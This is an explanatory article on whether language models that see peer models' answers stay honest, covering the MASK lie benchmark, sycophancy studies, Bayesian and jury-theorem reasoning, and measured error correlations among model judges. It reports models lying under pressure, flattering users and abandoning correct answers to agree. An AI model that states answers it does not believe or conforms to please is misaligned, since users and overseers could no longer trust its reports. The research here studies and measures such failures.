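# Honesty and agreement in language models: can a model learn to agree with its peers and stay truthful?

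## When is it dishonest for a model to agree?

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers train these programs further to answer questions and carry out tasks, as with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They also set several models to work on one problem. One model may give parts of a task to others and collect their results, or several models may answer the same question and then discuss it. Each model sees other models' answers before it gives its final answer, and it often changes its answer to match.

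When a model changes its answer to match other models' answers, the change can be an improvement, because the others may be right. But the model may also adopt their answer without judging it correct. An observer who sees only the final answer cannot tell which has happened, because the answer is the same either way.

### Terms

Truthfulness is how well a model's statements match the facts. Honesty is how well they match what the model takes to be true, as far as anyone can establish that. A model that repeats a popular misconception it takes to be true is honest but untruthful. If it still takes the misconception to be true but gives the textbook answer because an examiner expects it, it is truthful but dishonest. A model's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80% are correct.

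A peer is another model, real or simulated, whose answer the model sees and which has no authority over it. Agreement means giving the same answer as a peer, for whatever reason. Conformity means changing an answer towards that of peers, which may be justified. Calibrated deference means changing an answer by as much as the peers' reliability and independence warrant. Sycophantic conformity means changing it because somebody asserted or preferred an answer, by more than the assertion is worth as evidence. The field first used "sycophancy" to describe behaviour towards users. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a model that seeks human approval in unwanted ways.

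Honesty, so defined, presupposes that a model takes something to be true, and whether "belief" is the right word for that remains in dispute. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use a working definition in which a model's belief is the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt presses it to lie, provided that the answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should name Paris when asked, and should also direct a traveller in the south of France to Paris when they ask the way to the capital. Under this definition, a model whose answers shift from one neutral question to the next has no belief on the matter and so cannot lie about it. Larger models passed these consistency checks more often, which Ren and colleagues take as support for treating beliefs as measurable.

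A model's stable answers in private are one practical stand-in for its beliefs. Its stated probabilities are another, and they can reveal a change, such as a drop from 80% to 55%, even when the answer stays the same. But whatever distorts the answer may also distort the stated probability. Researchers can also look for beliefs in the model's internal representations, the numbers the network computes while producing an answer, which may show disagreement that the text does not. No single measure settles what a model believes, so a claim of dishonesty is much stronger when two of them support it.

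### One disagreement, five answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. A model working alone gives A a probability of 80%, then learns that its peers say B. How much it should lower that probability depends on how reliable the peers are and whether they reached B independently. In most of the cases below, the peers' answers are weak evidence and should lower the probability of A only to 65%. In case 2, they are strong evidence and should lower it to 30%.

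| Case | Probability of A that the evidence justifies | Probability the model ends up giving A | What the model says |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% | "A, with about 65% confidence" |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | "B, with about 70% confidence" |
| 3 | 65% | 65% | "B" |
| 4 | 65% | 30% | "B, with about 70% confidence" |
| 5 | 65% | 65% | "The group's answer is B, mine was A" |

Cases 1 and 2 are what one would want. The model takes its peers into account, by a little or by a lot, and reports where it ends up. (Keeping A is not a virtue in itself. A model that stayed at 80% in case 2 would be honest and wrong to stay.)

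In case 3, the model answers B while it still favours A. The answer is dishonest because the model offers it as its own, even though it contradicts what the model takes to be true. It is still dishonest if B later turns out to be correct, because honesty depends on what the speaker believed when making the statement.

In case 4, by contrast, the model is honest because it faithfully reports its new view and its confidence in it, but it is less truthful because it has moved much further than the evidence allows. Over a hundred questions like this one, A is correct about 65 times, so a model that answers B is correct about 35 times instead of 65. It is also badly calibrated, since it claims 70% confidence in answers that are right 35% of the time. The model says exactly the same thing in cases 2 and 4, which differ only in how much the peers' answers are worth as evidence.

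Case 5 shows that a group can have a joint answer without any member saying something false. "The group's answer is B" is a true report about the group, and "mine was A" is a true report about the model. However, "mine was A" could suggest that the model has since switched to B, so if it still favours A at 65%, "mine is still A" is safer. When a form has room for one letter and everyone concerned knows that the letter records the group's decision, a model can enter B without deceiving anyone. But if the reader takes the letter for the model's own judgement, the same entry is an example of case 3.

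### Two kinds of damage, two kinds of test

Training that pushes a model towards agreement can teach it to say things it does not believe, or to believe things too readily. Either problem can occur without the other, so a test for one can miss the other.

Truthfulness is easier to check than honesty. A tester asks a model questions with known answers, once before and once after it sees what its peers said. The harmful revision rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong, and the beneficial revision rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct. Neither rate measures honesty, and a model can even become more accurate by lying. Suppose a model still gives A an 80% probability when its peers' answers justify only 30%, but says B to fit in. It will be right about 70% of the time while misreporting its own view every time.

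A test of honesty compares a model's statement with a measure of its belief, so it doesn't need correct answers. The clearest example is MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), which has 1,500 test items, 1,000 of them public. Each item contains a proposition with a value to fill in, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, the true value, and two kinds of prompt. A pressure prompt, written by a person, creates a situation in which a false statement would serve some purpose, while belief prompts ask about the same matter neutrally. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, which include requests to invent statistics, to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and to stand by a falsehood the model produced earlier.

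The testers give the model the pressure prompt and separately ask it the neutral question three times. If the proposition is a simple yes or no, they also ask two indirect questions. Another language model then extracts the value, if any, that each response commits the tested model to, and a program compares these values. An example counts as a lie if the statement under pressure differs from the belief, and as an inaccuracy if the belief differs from the truth. Evasive responses and inconsistent beliefs go into separate categories and do not count as lies.

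Ren and colleagues ran this on 30 models, all from early 2025 or before. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Among the ten models whose lie rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least (26.6%) and Grok 2 most (63.0%), with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). These results show that a model's honesty cannot be inferred from its score for factual knowledge. They do not show that scale causes lying, because the correlation is across models from different companies, and Ren and colleagues attribute the differences to design decisions and fine-tuning.

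To check the automatic labels, the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and the two sets matched 86.4% of the time. They also removed the pressure on GPT-4o after it had answered and asked it, in effect, whether it had told the truth. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or clearly dishonest. The labels are therefore reliable enough to compare models, but not to establish that a model lied on a single question.

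MASK would need to be adapted to test agreement among peers. It applies pressure through instructions and situations. More importantly, it leaves out every prompt that might change what the model believes, such as one claiming that new evidence points the other way, and a peer's answer is that sort of prompt. If a tester asked a model in private, then showed it its peers' answers, and it now said B, the mismatch could be case 3, but it could equally be case 2 or case 4. To tell them apart, the tester has to measure belief again after the model has seen the peers' answers, in a setting where it has no incentive to agree with them.

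### Conformity in people

Psychologists faced the same ambiguity seventy years ago. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Solomon Asch described seating a student among several others who were secretly working with him. Each person said aloud in turn which of three lines matched a fourth in length. On 12 of the 18 trials, Asch's confederates all named the same wrong line. The subjects gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time on those trials, although about a quarter of them never did. People who matched such lines without a group made mistakes less than 1% of the time.

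When he interviewed the people who had yielded, some told him they had decided that they must be wrong and the group right, which is case 4 above. Others had gone along so as not to spoil his results, which is case 3, although they gave the same answers aloud.

Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard named the two motives in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Informational influence is following others because their answers are evidence about what is correct. Normative influence is following others to be accepted or to avoid conflict. To separate the two motives, Deutsch and Gerard had some subjects judge lines face to face with the group, while others sat behind partitions and answered anonymously by pressing a button. Anonymity reduced conformity, as expected if part of the effect was normative, but did not eliminate it. In another condition,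 subjects still answered behind partitions, but the groups that made the fewest errors were promised a prize. Conformity rose sharply, so a reward for collective accuracy made individuals less accurate.

These terms also apply to language models, but nobody has shown that a model wants to be accepted. Normative influence here therefore means only a tendency to agree that does not depend on what the others' answers are worth as evidence. Informational influence does not guarantee a good result, since it covers both the justified move in case 2 and the excessive one in case 4. The equivalent of the anonymous booth is asking the model again where agreement brings it nothing.

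### Where a habit of agreeing could come from

After pre-training, the first training on raw text, a language model can continue a conversation in many different ways. Developers then train it further to narrow this range. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to reproduce good responses to a set of prompts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict their choices and scores new responses accordingly. Developers then train the assistant to produce responses with high scores. Preference training is fine-tuning on such pairs to make the preferred response more likely. Its common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate preference model.

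If raters like to hear that they are right, training on their choices will reward agreement with them. Sharma and colleagues tested this suspicion in 2023. They first showed that five assistants of the time tended to agree with users: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In one experiment they asked a factual question and answered the reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants sometimes abandoned correct answers, even when they had stated high confidence in them, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In another experiment, the user mentioned a wrong answer but said they were really not sure of it. This reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2 and the smallest in GPT-4.

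Sharma and colleagues then examined the training data. They drew 15,000 pairs of responses from a public set of human preferences that Anthropic had collected, and had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated views. A statistical model learned to predict from these features which response the human had picked, and was correct for 71.3% of the pairs it had not seen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and the raters also rewarded truthfulness. When they optimised responses against the preference model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

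Later work has narrowed the finding further. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three preference datasets, including the one from 2023, using a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses validate the user somewhat more on average, but ties are common, and the largest margins in favour of agreement often occur where agreement is appropriate. This matters for the older result because a rater who prefers agreement with a correct user is not rewarding sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy at successive stages in the training of three open models. Most of it is already present after pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and the preference stage often adds little or nothing. For every model, the four most sycophantic datasets came from supervised fine-tuning.

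Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become flattering. The company explained that it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions, such as the thumbs-up button. The most likely interpretation of the evidence is that preference data can teach a model to flatter if a developer relies on it heavily enough, and that a model can also learn to flatter in other ways. This evidence all concerns deference to users. Peer models don't give thumbs-up ratings, so we need separate evidence on whether models also defer to each other.

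### What developers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and these bear fairly directly on the five cases. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets the stricter-sounding standard. It says Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, should not tell even white lies, and should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It counts misleading implicature and selective emphasis as deception. It also calls deliberately vague answers meant to placate people or avoid controversy epistemic cowardice, and treats them as violations of honesty. MASK does not count dodging a question as lying, so a model that gave a deliberately vague answer to avoid disagreeing with its peers would pass the benchmark but fall short of Anthropic's standard.

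The constitution rules out case 3. It also requires calibration, so case 4 is a failing too, although not a lie. Case 5 rests on the constitution's principle that honesty norms apply to sincere assertions but not to performative ones, which both sides know do not directly express the speaker's own view. A spokesman's "we have settled on B" is performative as long as the listener understands that he is speaking as a spokesman.

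OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec at the end of October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces five underlying values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The rule most closely related to flattery is the one on objectivity. Users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the model should not infer such a wish merely from a guess about what the person wants to hear. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an earlier revision, in August, that clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises.

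The two companies differ mainly in method. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action and Anthropic's as an attempt to shape character. The two documents give similar guidance on saying B while favouring A. Anthropic concedes in its preface that Claude's behaviour may depart from the document, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports a similar admission from OpenAI.

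The constitution uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. Another AI agent in the conversation is usually not a principal, so Claude need not follow its instructions. When Claude hands out work to copies of itself, it acts as their principal and treats what they send back as information, not instructions. OpenAI's Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command from the company through developers to users, which also leaves out peer models. thezvi notes that the Spec's list of risks now includes manipulation by third parties as a separate item.

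So neither scheme gives a model a reason to agree with a peer just because the peer said so. The peer's answer can still count as evidence, and under the constitution, Claude should use judgement in deciding how much to trust it. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there are clear signs of a fault, but should be sceptical of a low-quality website. Another model's opinion could deserve any level of trust between these two.

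## When should a model change its answer because others disagree?

The five cases took it as given how far the peers' answers should move the model. Bayes' rule is the standard way to work that out, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of A are the probability of A divided by the probability of B, so a model that gives A 80% has odds of 4 to 1. When the peers answer, the odds change like this:

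new odds of A = old odds of A × (chance of these answers if A is correct ÷ chance of these answers if B is correct)

Statisticians call the part in brackets the likelihood ratio. It is everything that the peers' answers contribute.

Suppose three peers all say B, and each is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is correct. If A is correct, a given peer says B 30% of the time. If B is correct, it says B 70% of the time. One peer's answer therefore multiplies the odds of A by 3/7. If the three err independently, the new odds are 4 × (3/7)³, or about 0.31, which is a probability of 24% for A. The model should switch to B. (Two such peers would have been enough, since they bring A down to 42%.)

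Now suppose the three peers are copies of one program that always give the same answer. Once the first has said B, the other two votes add no evidence. The odds for A become 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7, which is a probability of 63%. The model should keep its answer with less confidence, whereas the same three votes from independent peers would justify switching to B.

The calculation requires peers to be independent only in the sense that, given the correct answer, one peer's mistake does not make another's more likely, and the peers' mistakes are unrelated to the model's own. Two accurate peers can meet this requirement and still often agree, because both are right.

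Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted vote. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, give a peer that is right with probability p a weight of log(p/(1 − p)) on a two-option question. A peer that is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85, and one that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, so one 90% peer outweighs two 70% peers. A peer at chance has zero weight. A peer below chance has negative weight, so its vote for B is evidence for A. With more options, agreement between peers counts for more if wrong answers are spread evenly across the options, because two peers are then less likely to pick the same wrong answer by accident.

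### The peer that agrees with anything

Some peers would endorse any answer they saw. Such a peer is as likely to say "A" when A is false as when it is true, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the model's confidence in A. If a model that was 80% confident in A mistook three of these peers for independent ones who are right 70% of the time, its confidence would wrongly rise to 98%.

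In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) model a learner that states a hypothesis and a partner that replies with examples that fit it. The learner treats the examples as a fair sample of the world and updates by Bayes' rule. Averaged over many learners, beliefs are the same after the first exchange as before it, so the group gets no closer to the truth. But each learner becomes more and more confident in whichever hypothesis it started with. This happens even if the learner has no bias of its own, because it is wrong about where the examples come from.

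An experiment also tested the analysis on 557 people, who had to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 (all three numbers are even) with the help of a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. Of those who saw random sequences that obeyed the rule, 29.5% found it. Only 5.9% found it when the chatbot behaved as it normally does, and 8.4% when it was instructed to confirm their guesses. Because the learners were human, the experiment supports the analysis but doesn't show that a model would be misled in the same way.

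### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions of his original theorem: every voter picks one of exactly two options, all voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and they vote independently. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters and 90% with nine.

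Under these assumptions, only the margin of a vote matters, because opposing votes cancel. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Before anyone sees the votes, the majority has a 93.8% chance of being right. After an eight-to-six split, the chance is 84.5%, the same as when two advisers agree. A model that sees its peers split eight to six should therefore respond as it would to two peers who agree.

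Their paper also points out that imperfect peers who judge independently should disagree quite often. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers will be on each side about 61% of the time. If peers disagree much less than this, and easy questions or unequal accuracy don't explain it, they are probably not independent.

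Some of Condorcet's assumptions are easy to relax for language models. Weighting the votes can account for unequal competence, and versions of the theorem exist for more than two options. The assumption that voters are competent is more fragile, because models may be right less than half the time on questions where a misconception is common. Adding voters then makes the majority less accurate. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35% of the time, and a majority vote of nine only 27%.

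The independence assumption plainly fails. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that it is also in tension with the competence assumption. If all the voters have read the same misleading textbook, their errors are correlated. Considering only questions on which the book misleads restores independence, but the voters are no longer competent on those questions. They conclude that the claim that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises, but that the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable still holds.

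Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate how accurate a majority vote can become as voters are added. They treat each voter's judgement as the sum of a shared part and an individual part. Voting averages out only the individual part. If ρ is the correlation between the voters' underlying judgements and each voter is right with probability p, the error rate of a majority vote among infinitely many voters is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They measured a ρ of about 0.6 between open-weight models of different families. At ρ = 0.6, if each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority of an infinite committee is right 75% of the time.

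### Aumann's agreement theorem

Unlike Condorcet's voters, who never talk to each other, the two people in Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem exchange opinions. As *Aumann's theorem beyond ontology* (2026) states it, two people who start from the same prior probabilities and update by Bayes' rule must assign the same probability to an event if their probabilities for it are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

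A model can infer something about a peer's evidence from the peer's opinion. Suppose two models both start at 50% for A. One sees evidence that takes it to 80%, the other sees separate evidence that takes it to 10%, and they tell each other these figures. Each can work out how strong the other's evidence must have been, and multiplying the odds (4 × 1/9) takes both to 31%, rather than to the 45% they would get by averaging. If both had instead reached 80% on separate evidence, both should go up to 94%.

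For real language models, the need for common knowledge is the lesser worry. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that substantial disagreement remains impossible when common knowledge holds only approximately. The exchange need not be endless either. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) cites Scott Aaronson's result that the number of messages two such people need to come within ε of each other with probability 1 − δ grows as 1/(δε²), however complicated the subject is. For a gap of 0.1 and a probability of 90%, that is on the order of a thousand messages, which is not many for two programs.

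The assumption of a common prior is harder to justify. Models from different developers learn from different mixtures of text and receive different training afterwards, so they may interpret the same evidence differently. A model whose answer changes when someone rewords the question also lacks the single probability that a Bayesian would report. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) proves related results for learners that have a training sample or a series of past cases instead of a prior, but these learners are algorithms designed to meet the theorem's conditions.

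In many set-ups, a model also sees only its peer's answer, such as the letter B, which the peer could hold with 51% or 99% confidence. If training has taught the peer to go along with others, even its stated confidence no longer shows what evidence it had. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the shared conclusion is true. If two models agree because one of them gave in, they have reached the agreement the theorem describes without pooling their evidence, which is what makes agreement valuable.

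### Disagreement between equals

In the example with separate evidence, each model can learn from the other. It is less obvious what to do when both have seen the same evidence and still disagree, which is the usual situation when several models answer one question from one prompt. Philosophers have argued about this since the early 2000s. They use "peer" to mean someone with the same evidence and an equally good record of judging it. A peer model may be much better or worse than the one it disagrees with, so "equal" is a safer word here for what philosophers mean.

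Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, describes two people with equally good eyesight watching the finish of a horse race. One thinks horse A won narrowly, and the other thinks horse B did. Most people think both should suspend judgement. The same goes for two people whose thermometers have equally good records, if one shows 68 degrees and the other 72. It would be odd to trust a reading because it came from your own thermometer.

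Conciliatory views, which Adam Elga and David Christensen both defended in 2007, extend this to judgement in general. In Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Neither has a reason, apart from the disputed sum, to think the other made the mistake. Elga argues that someone who favoured his own opinion in every dispute with an equal would gradually come to regard himself as the better judge, without ever having checked who was right.

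The strictest version is the equal weight view, which gives an equal's opinion the same weight as one's own. Kelly accepts the verdict on the thermometers but rejects the general rule, mainly because it ignores the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a hypothesis to 20%, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. If they split the difference, both end at 80%. Kelly argues that the equal weight view would count this shared opinion as reasonable, even though it comes from averaging two unreasonable ones. His own total evidence view treats an equal's opinion as one more piece of evidence to weigh with the original evidence, which still favours whoever read it correctly.

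Defenders of conciliation reply that the rule covers only how to respond to disagreement. If two people misread the evidence and then meet halfway, they respond correctly to the disagreement, but that does not excuse their earlier mistake. One can accept the rule without calling their 80% confidence reasonable.

One difficulty with Kelly's view is that both sides will think it favours them. The person who misread the evidence feels just as sure as the one who read it properly. Kelly quotes Richard Feldman, who argues that an honest description of such a situation acknowledges its symmetry. A model that kept its answer whenever the evidence seemed to support it would also keep its mistakes. Kelly's defenders can answer that a standard can be correct even if people misapply it. Someone with a valid proof has better grounds than someone with an invalid one, even if both feel confident. The conciliatory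 rule is no easier to apply, since people can also be wrong about who their equals are.

The odds calculation shows fairly precisely where Kelly and the equal weight view differ. If the model is at 80% and a peer who is right 80% of the time disagrees, the new odds are 4 × 1/4 = 1, so the model should drop to 50%, as the equal weight view holds. If the evidence on this question is unusually clear and the model is justifiably at 95%, the same peer's disagreement makes the odds 19 × 1/4, and the model drops only to 83%, which seems to support Kelly. A defender of equal weight will reply that a question that is easy for the model should be easy for its equal too, so the peer's figure should also be 95%, which brings the model back to 50%.

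Whether a language model should change its answer depends largely on whether it can check that answer. If the question is a multiplication, the model can redo it by another method, which gives fresh evidence that may well settle the dispute. If the question asks for a date that the model recalls from training, answering again adds very little evidence, and the model is roughly in the position of the thermometer.

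### How often models make the same mistakes

Whether a model should change its answer when others disagree depends on how independent their answers are, which researchers have measured in several ways. In the studies below, each model answered alone, so the results show how much evidence several answers provide, not how a model reacts to them.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. They used existing data from two public leaderboards, covering 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm and 349 models on 12,032 questions from HuggingFace. When both models were wrong, their answers matched 60% of the time on Helm and 42% of the time on HuggingFace. Random picks among the wrong options would match 33% of the time on Helm and 12.7% of the time on HuggingFace,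 where most questions have ten options. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated.

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also gave the same wrong answer more often, even after accounting for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A model that saw matching answers under those two names would have good reason to treat them as independent evidence.

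Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined the link between models' accuracy and the similarity of their mistakes. Raw agreement is a misleading measure because two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions. Their measure, CAPA, takes two models' observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divides by the largest value that difference could take. It also uses the probability a model gives to each option, not just its top choice. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in instruction-tuned models.

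Part of the trend could come from faulty answer keys. Where the key is wrong, models that agree on the correct answer are all marked wrong, and this will affect accurate models more. Faulty keys probably don't explain all of it, because the correlations also appear in tasks with quite different kinds of answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, against the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 between small models' errors on rough numerical estimates, using measures that extreme values do not distort. An audit of its answer key flagged 5.5% of the items, and removing them changed the average error very little.

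Several papers from 2026 convert such correlations into a number of independent judges, where a judge is a model that grades answers or picks the better of two. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right on 72% of items and the best single model on 71.8%, while independent judges with the same accuracy as the nine would have reached about 94%. All nine agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items.

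In Kohli's test, an answer is "right" if it matches the majority of 100 human annotators. He deliberately included many items that divided the annotators, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But a separate test in which the models chose between two responses gave nearly the same figure, 2.0.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared small open-weight models with three recent frontier models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On 400 pairs of responses, each frontier model picked the better response 91–93% of the time. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, with a correlation of 0.56, so three votes from rival companies were worth about 1.4 independent votes. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07, so a weaker peer that errs differently can add more independent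 evidence than another strong one. However, a panel with more weak models isn't necessarily more accurate. Adding five small models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges, but the majority vote of the three-model panel was still more accurate (93.3% against 91.5%).

We can apply these correlations to the original example. Suppose the three peers all repeat a single answer with some probability and otherwise answer independently. That probability is then the correlation between their errors. The model should switch to B if the correlation is below 0.32 and keep A if it is above. The last column of the table gives the result for each measured value, including one from *SynthAVE* (2026), which had 21 judge configurations check labels for products in online shops.

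| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Probability of A after three peers say B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 45% |
| *SynthAVE*: product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 52% |
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 53% |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 57% |

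In three of the four rows, the model should stick with A even though all three peers agree on a different answer. The column is only an illustration, because it assumes the peers are 70% accurate in every row, which is far too low for the frontier models, and other patterns of dependence with the same average correlation would give different results.

Asking the same model several times is close to the case of the copies. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four kinds of yes-or-no checking, and found that the underlying judgements in repeated samples from one model had a median correlation of 1.00. Taking the majority of three samples barely reduced errors.

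Different company names are weak evidence that peers are independent, because findings on model families are mixed. *Hidden Clones* (2026) supports a rule like counting each family once, on the grounds that a large family with nearly identical errors is worth about one vote. In *SynthAVE*, however, the correlation was 0.53 within families and still 0.34 across them. Hossain and colleagues found a clear family pattern on one dataset and none on another, while Li and Hai found no reliable effect of family after accounting for capability and task.

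### What a model would have to know

Whether a model should defer to its peers depends on three quantities, and an error in any of them can reverse the decision. The first is the model's own reliability. Suppose it claims 95% confidence in answers that are right 80% of the time, and three independent peers, each right 70% of the time, all choose the other of two possible answers. The model will calculate odds of 19 × (3/7)³ and keep its answer at 60% confidence, when the correct figure is 24%. An overconfident model will change its answer too rarely even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

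The model also needs to know how reliable its peers are on this kind of question. If the three are right 60% of the time instead of 70%, A stays at 54% and the model should not switch. A model cannot safely judge reliability by how sensible the peers' answers look. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key, and the graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A model that rated its peers this way would give the most weight to those that share its mistakes and are therefore least able to correct them.

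Rozza and colleagues estimate each model's reliability without an answer key. Their method starts with guesses about which answers are correct, scores each model against them, uses the scores to improve the guesses, and repeats until both stop changing. With nine small models on 1,560 questions, a vote weighted this way reached 76.9% accuracy, two points above the best single model and about as good as a vote with weights fitted to known answers. The method assumes that the models err independently, so models that share errors can wrongly score as reliable. Weighting helps when some peers are more reliable than others, but it can't add evidence that the peers lack. When Kohli tried methods of this kind on his panel, they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when he gave the methods the correct answers.

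Finally, the model should consider how independent the peers' errors are, both from one another and from its own. Suppose a model that is right 80% of the time disagrees with a single peer that is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the model's confidence in its answer should fall to 63%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, it should fall only to about 69%. With correlated errors, the two make more of their mistakes together, and those mistakes don't show up as disagreements. The more accurate of the two is then right in a larger share of the disagreements that remain.

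Measuring the correlation between peers requires many questions with known correct answers, so three answers to one question are not enough. Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small trusted set for this purpose. A developer could measure the correlation in advance and put it in the prompt, along with each peer's accuracy and whether the peers had seen each other's answers. That last detail matters because a peer that answers after the others may be repeating them, which is how cascades start in groups. Experiments are needed to test whether models would use this information properly.

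## Do other models' answers correct a model more often than they mislead it?

Most experiments on peer influence show the model what other participants answered, but don't tell it how accurate they are or whether they worked independently. Researchers usually write the peers' answers themselves, so no second model takes part. Nearly all the results below come from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and most come from multiple-choice questions.

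### The two-round experiment

The model answers each question twice, first alone and then after seeing its peers' answers. If t is the correct answer, a₁ the model's first answer and a₂ its second, the two revision rates are conditional probabilities:

harmful revision rate = P(a₂ ≠ t | a₁ = t)

beneficial revision rate = P(a₂ = t | a₁ ≠ t)

Each rate is a share of the answers that could have changed in that direction, so equal rates do not mean equal numbers of changed answers. If a model starts out right on 80 of 100 questions and both rates are 50%, it loses 40 correct answers and gains 10.

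In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) ran this experiment on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used 2,500 questions from seven datasets of logic puzzles, factual questions and common-sense reasoning. In the second round, the model's first answer stayed in the conversation, and six peers with ordinary first names each stated a choice without giving a reason. The prompt told the model it could keep or change its answer.

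In the mixed panel, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The other panels were unanimously correct or unanimously wrong. The harmful revision rate rose from 15.6% with the mixed panel to 62.9% with the wrong panel, while the beneficial revision rate rose from 32.7% with the mixed panel to 51.5% with the correct panel. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct.

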